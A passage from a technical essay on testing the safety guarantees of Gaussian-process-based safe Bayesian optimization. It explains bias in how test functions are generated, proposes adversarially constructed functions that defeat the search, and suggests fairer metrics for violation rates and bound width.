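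Kernel sums probably have few sharp turns, even though the norm bound permits them, because little of their squared norm is at high frequencies. If the centres are random and the weights independent, the share of the squared norm at each frequency is, on average, proportional to the kernel's Fourier transform. For a squared exponential kernel, about 95% of the squared norm is therefore at wavelengths longer than 3.2 lengthscales. In the basis method, each chosen basis function receives the same share on average.

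This bias probably explains why the 2021 test with too long a lengthscale revealed the band's failures only with functions built from the orthonormal basis.

The same bias makes the Matérn result less reassuring. Fiedler and colleagues had a ready-made orthonormal basis only for the squared exponential kernel, so they built all their Matérn functions as kernel sums. A multiplier of 2 may be safer with a Matérn kernel, or these functions may just have been easier to bound.

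The basis method also generates random functions rather than searching for the worst one, and a random function is unlikely to drop exactly where the algorithm is about to step. The zero violations with the true norm are therefore reassuring mainly because a theorem supports them, and the same result would be much weaker evidence for a method without a theorem.

### A test that would separate a robust bound from a wide one

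A fair test should include functions built to defeat the algorithm. In a simulation, the researcher can build one from a recorded search.

1. Run the search on an ordinary function and record the settings it tries and the noise.
2. Before each new setting $x^*$, find the smoothest function $s$ that has the true values at all the settings tried so far.
3. Calculate the lowest value at $x^*$ that any function with norm at most $B$ and the same values at those settings could take. This is $s(x^*) - \sqrt{B^2 - \|s\|_k^2}\;\sigma(x^*)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise-free standard deviation.
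4. If that value is below the safety threshold, replace the original function with the one that attains it.

The new function agrees with the old one at every setting tried so far, so with the same noise the search would make the same choices and then run an unsafe experiment at $x^*$. Repeating the search many times with fresh noise shows how often it fails on this function.

For example, suppose the search measures a value of 2 at one setting without noise, the safety threshold is 0, and the lengthscale is 0.2. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound at a setting 0.16 away is 0.08, so the search certifies that setting as safe. But a function of norm 10 that equals 2 at the measured setting can be as low as −5.3 at the certified one.

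A practitioner may reasonably object that no real robot behaves like that, which amounts to claiming a smaller norm bound or a different kernel. If the practitioner states that claim, the test can use the hardest function that satisfies it. The test should also include functions that slightly break the stated assumptions, for instance with a norm 25% above $B$, because a user's assumptions will often be a little wrong.

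A violation anywhere in a search should count as a failure of the whole search. If every search of 20 experiments ends in a crash, counting individual experiments gives a violation rate of 5% instead of 100%. The results should include the violation rate on the worst function as well as the average. Stenger and colleagues recommend medians and interquartile ranges for comparing performance, but the median violation rate could be zero even if the search nearly always fails on one function.

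Testing a smaller $\delta$ takes more runs. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound allows 100 failures in 10,000 runs per function, which is enough to detect a failure rate of 2% or more. With $\delta = 0.0001$, it allows only one failure, so the test needs many more runs.

A researcher can test whether a bound is robust or just wide by comparing it with an ordinary band that uses the same wrong kernel and a constant multiplier, raised until the two bands have the same average width. If both bands contain the hard functions equally often, the new method has added only width. The robust band from 2021 would have failed this test because it extended about 95 to either side of functions that never exceeded 2, and an ordinary band that wide would also have contained every function.

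*Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) compares a new bound with those of Fiedler, Capone and their colleagues, using a score that combines coverage with interval width. The new bound had the best score throughout the comparison of intervals for individual test points, and on five of six data sets in a second comparison. The score penalizes very wide bands, but a band that misses points can still score well by being narrow, so separate figures for coverage and width would be more useful for safety. The comparisons also used fixed data sets, so they don't show how far a search would have explored.

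A test of safe exploration therefore also needs to report how many searches never started, what share of the reachable safe settings each search certified, and how much it improved on its starting point. The last measure matters because a search that begins near the maximum can score well without moving.

Finally, the researcher shouldn't calculate the norm bound, slope limit or lengthscale range from the test function. Stenger and colleagues similarly warn against using information from the final test problems to choose hyperparameters in benchmarks generally. The researcher should set each method's constants by a rule that a user could follow before the first experiment, such as calculating them from an imperfect simulator. The test would then include the error in those constants, which the 2024 comparison left out by giving LoSBO a nearly exact slope limit.
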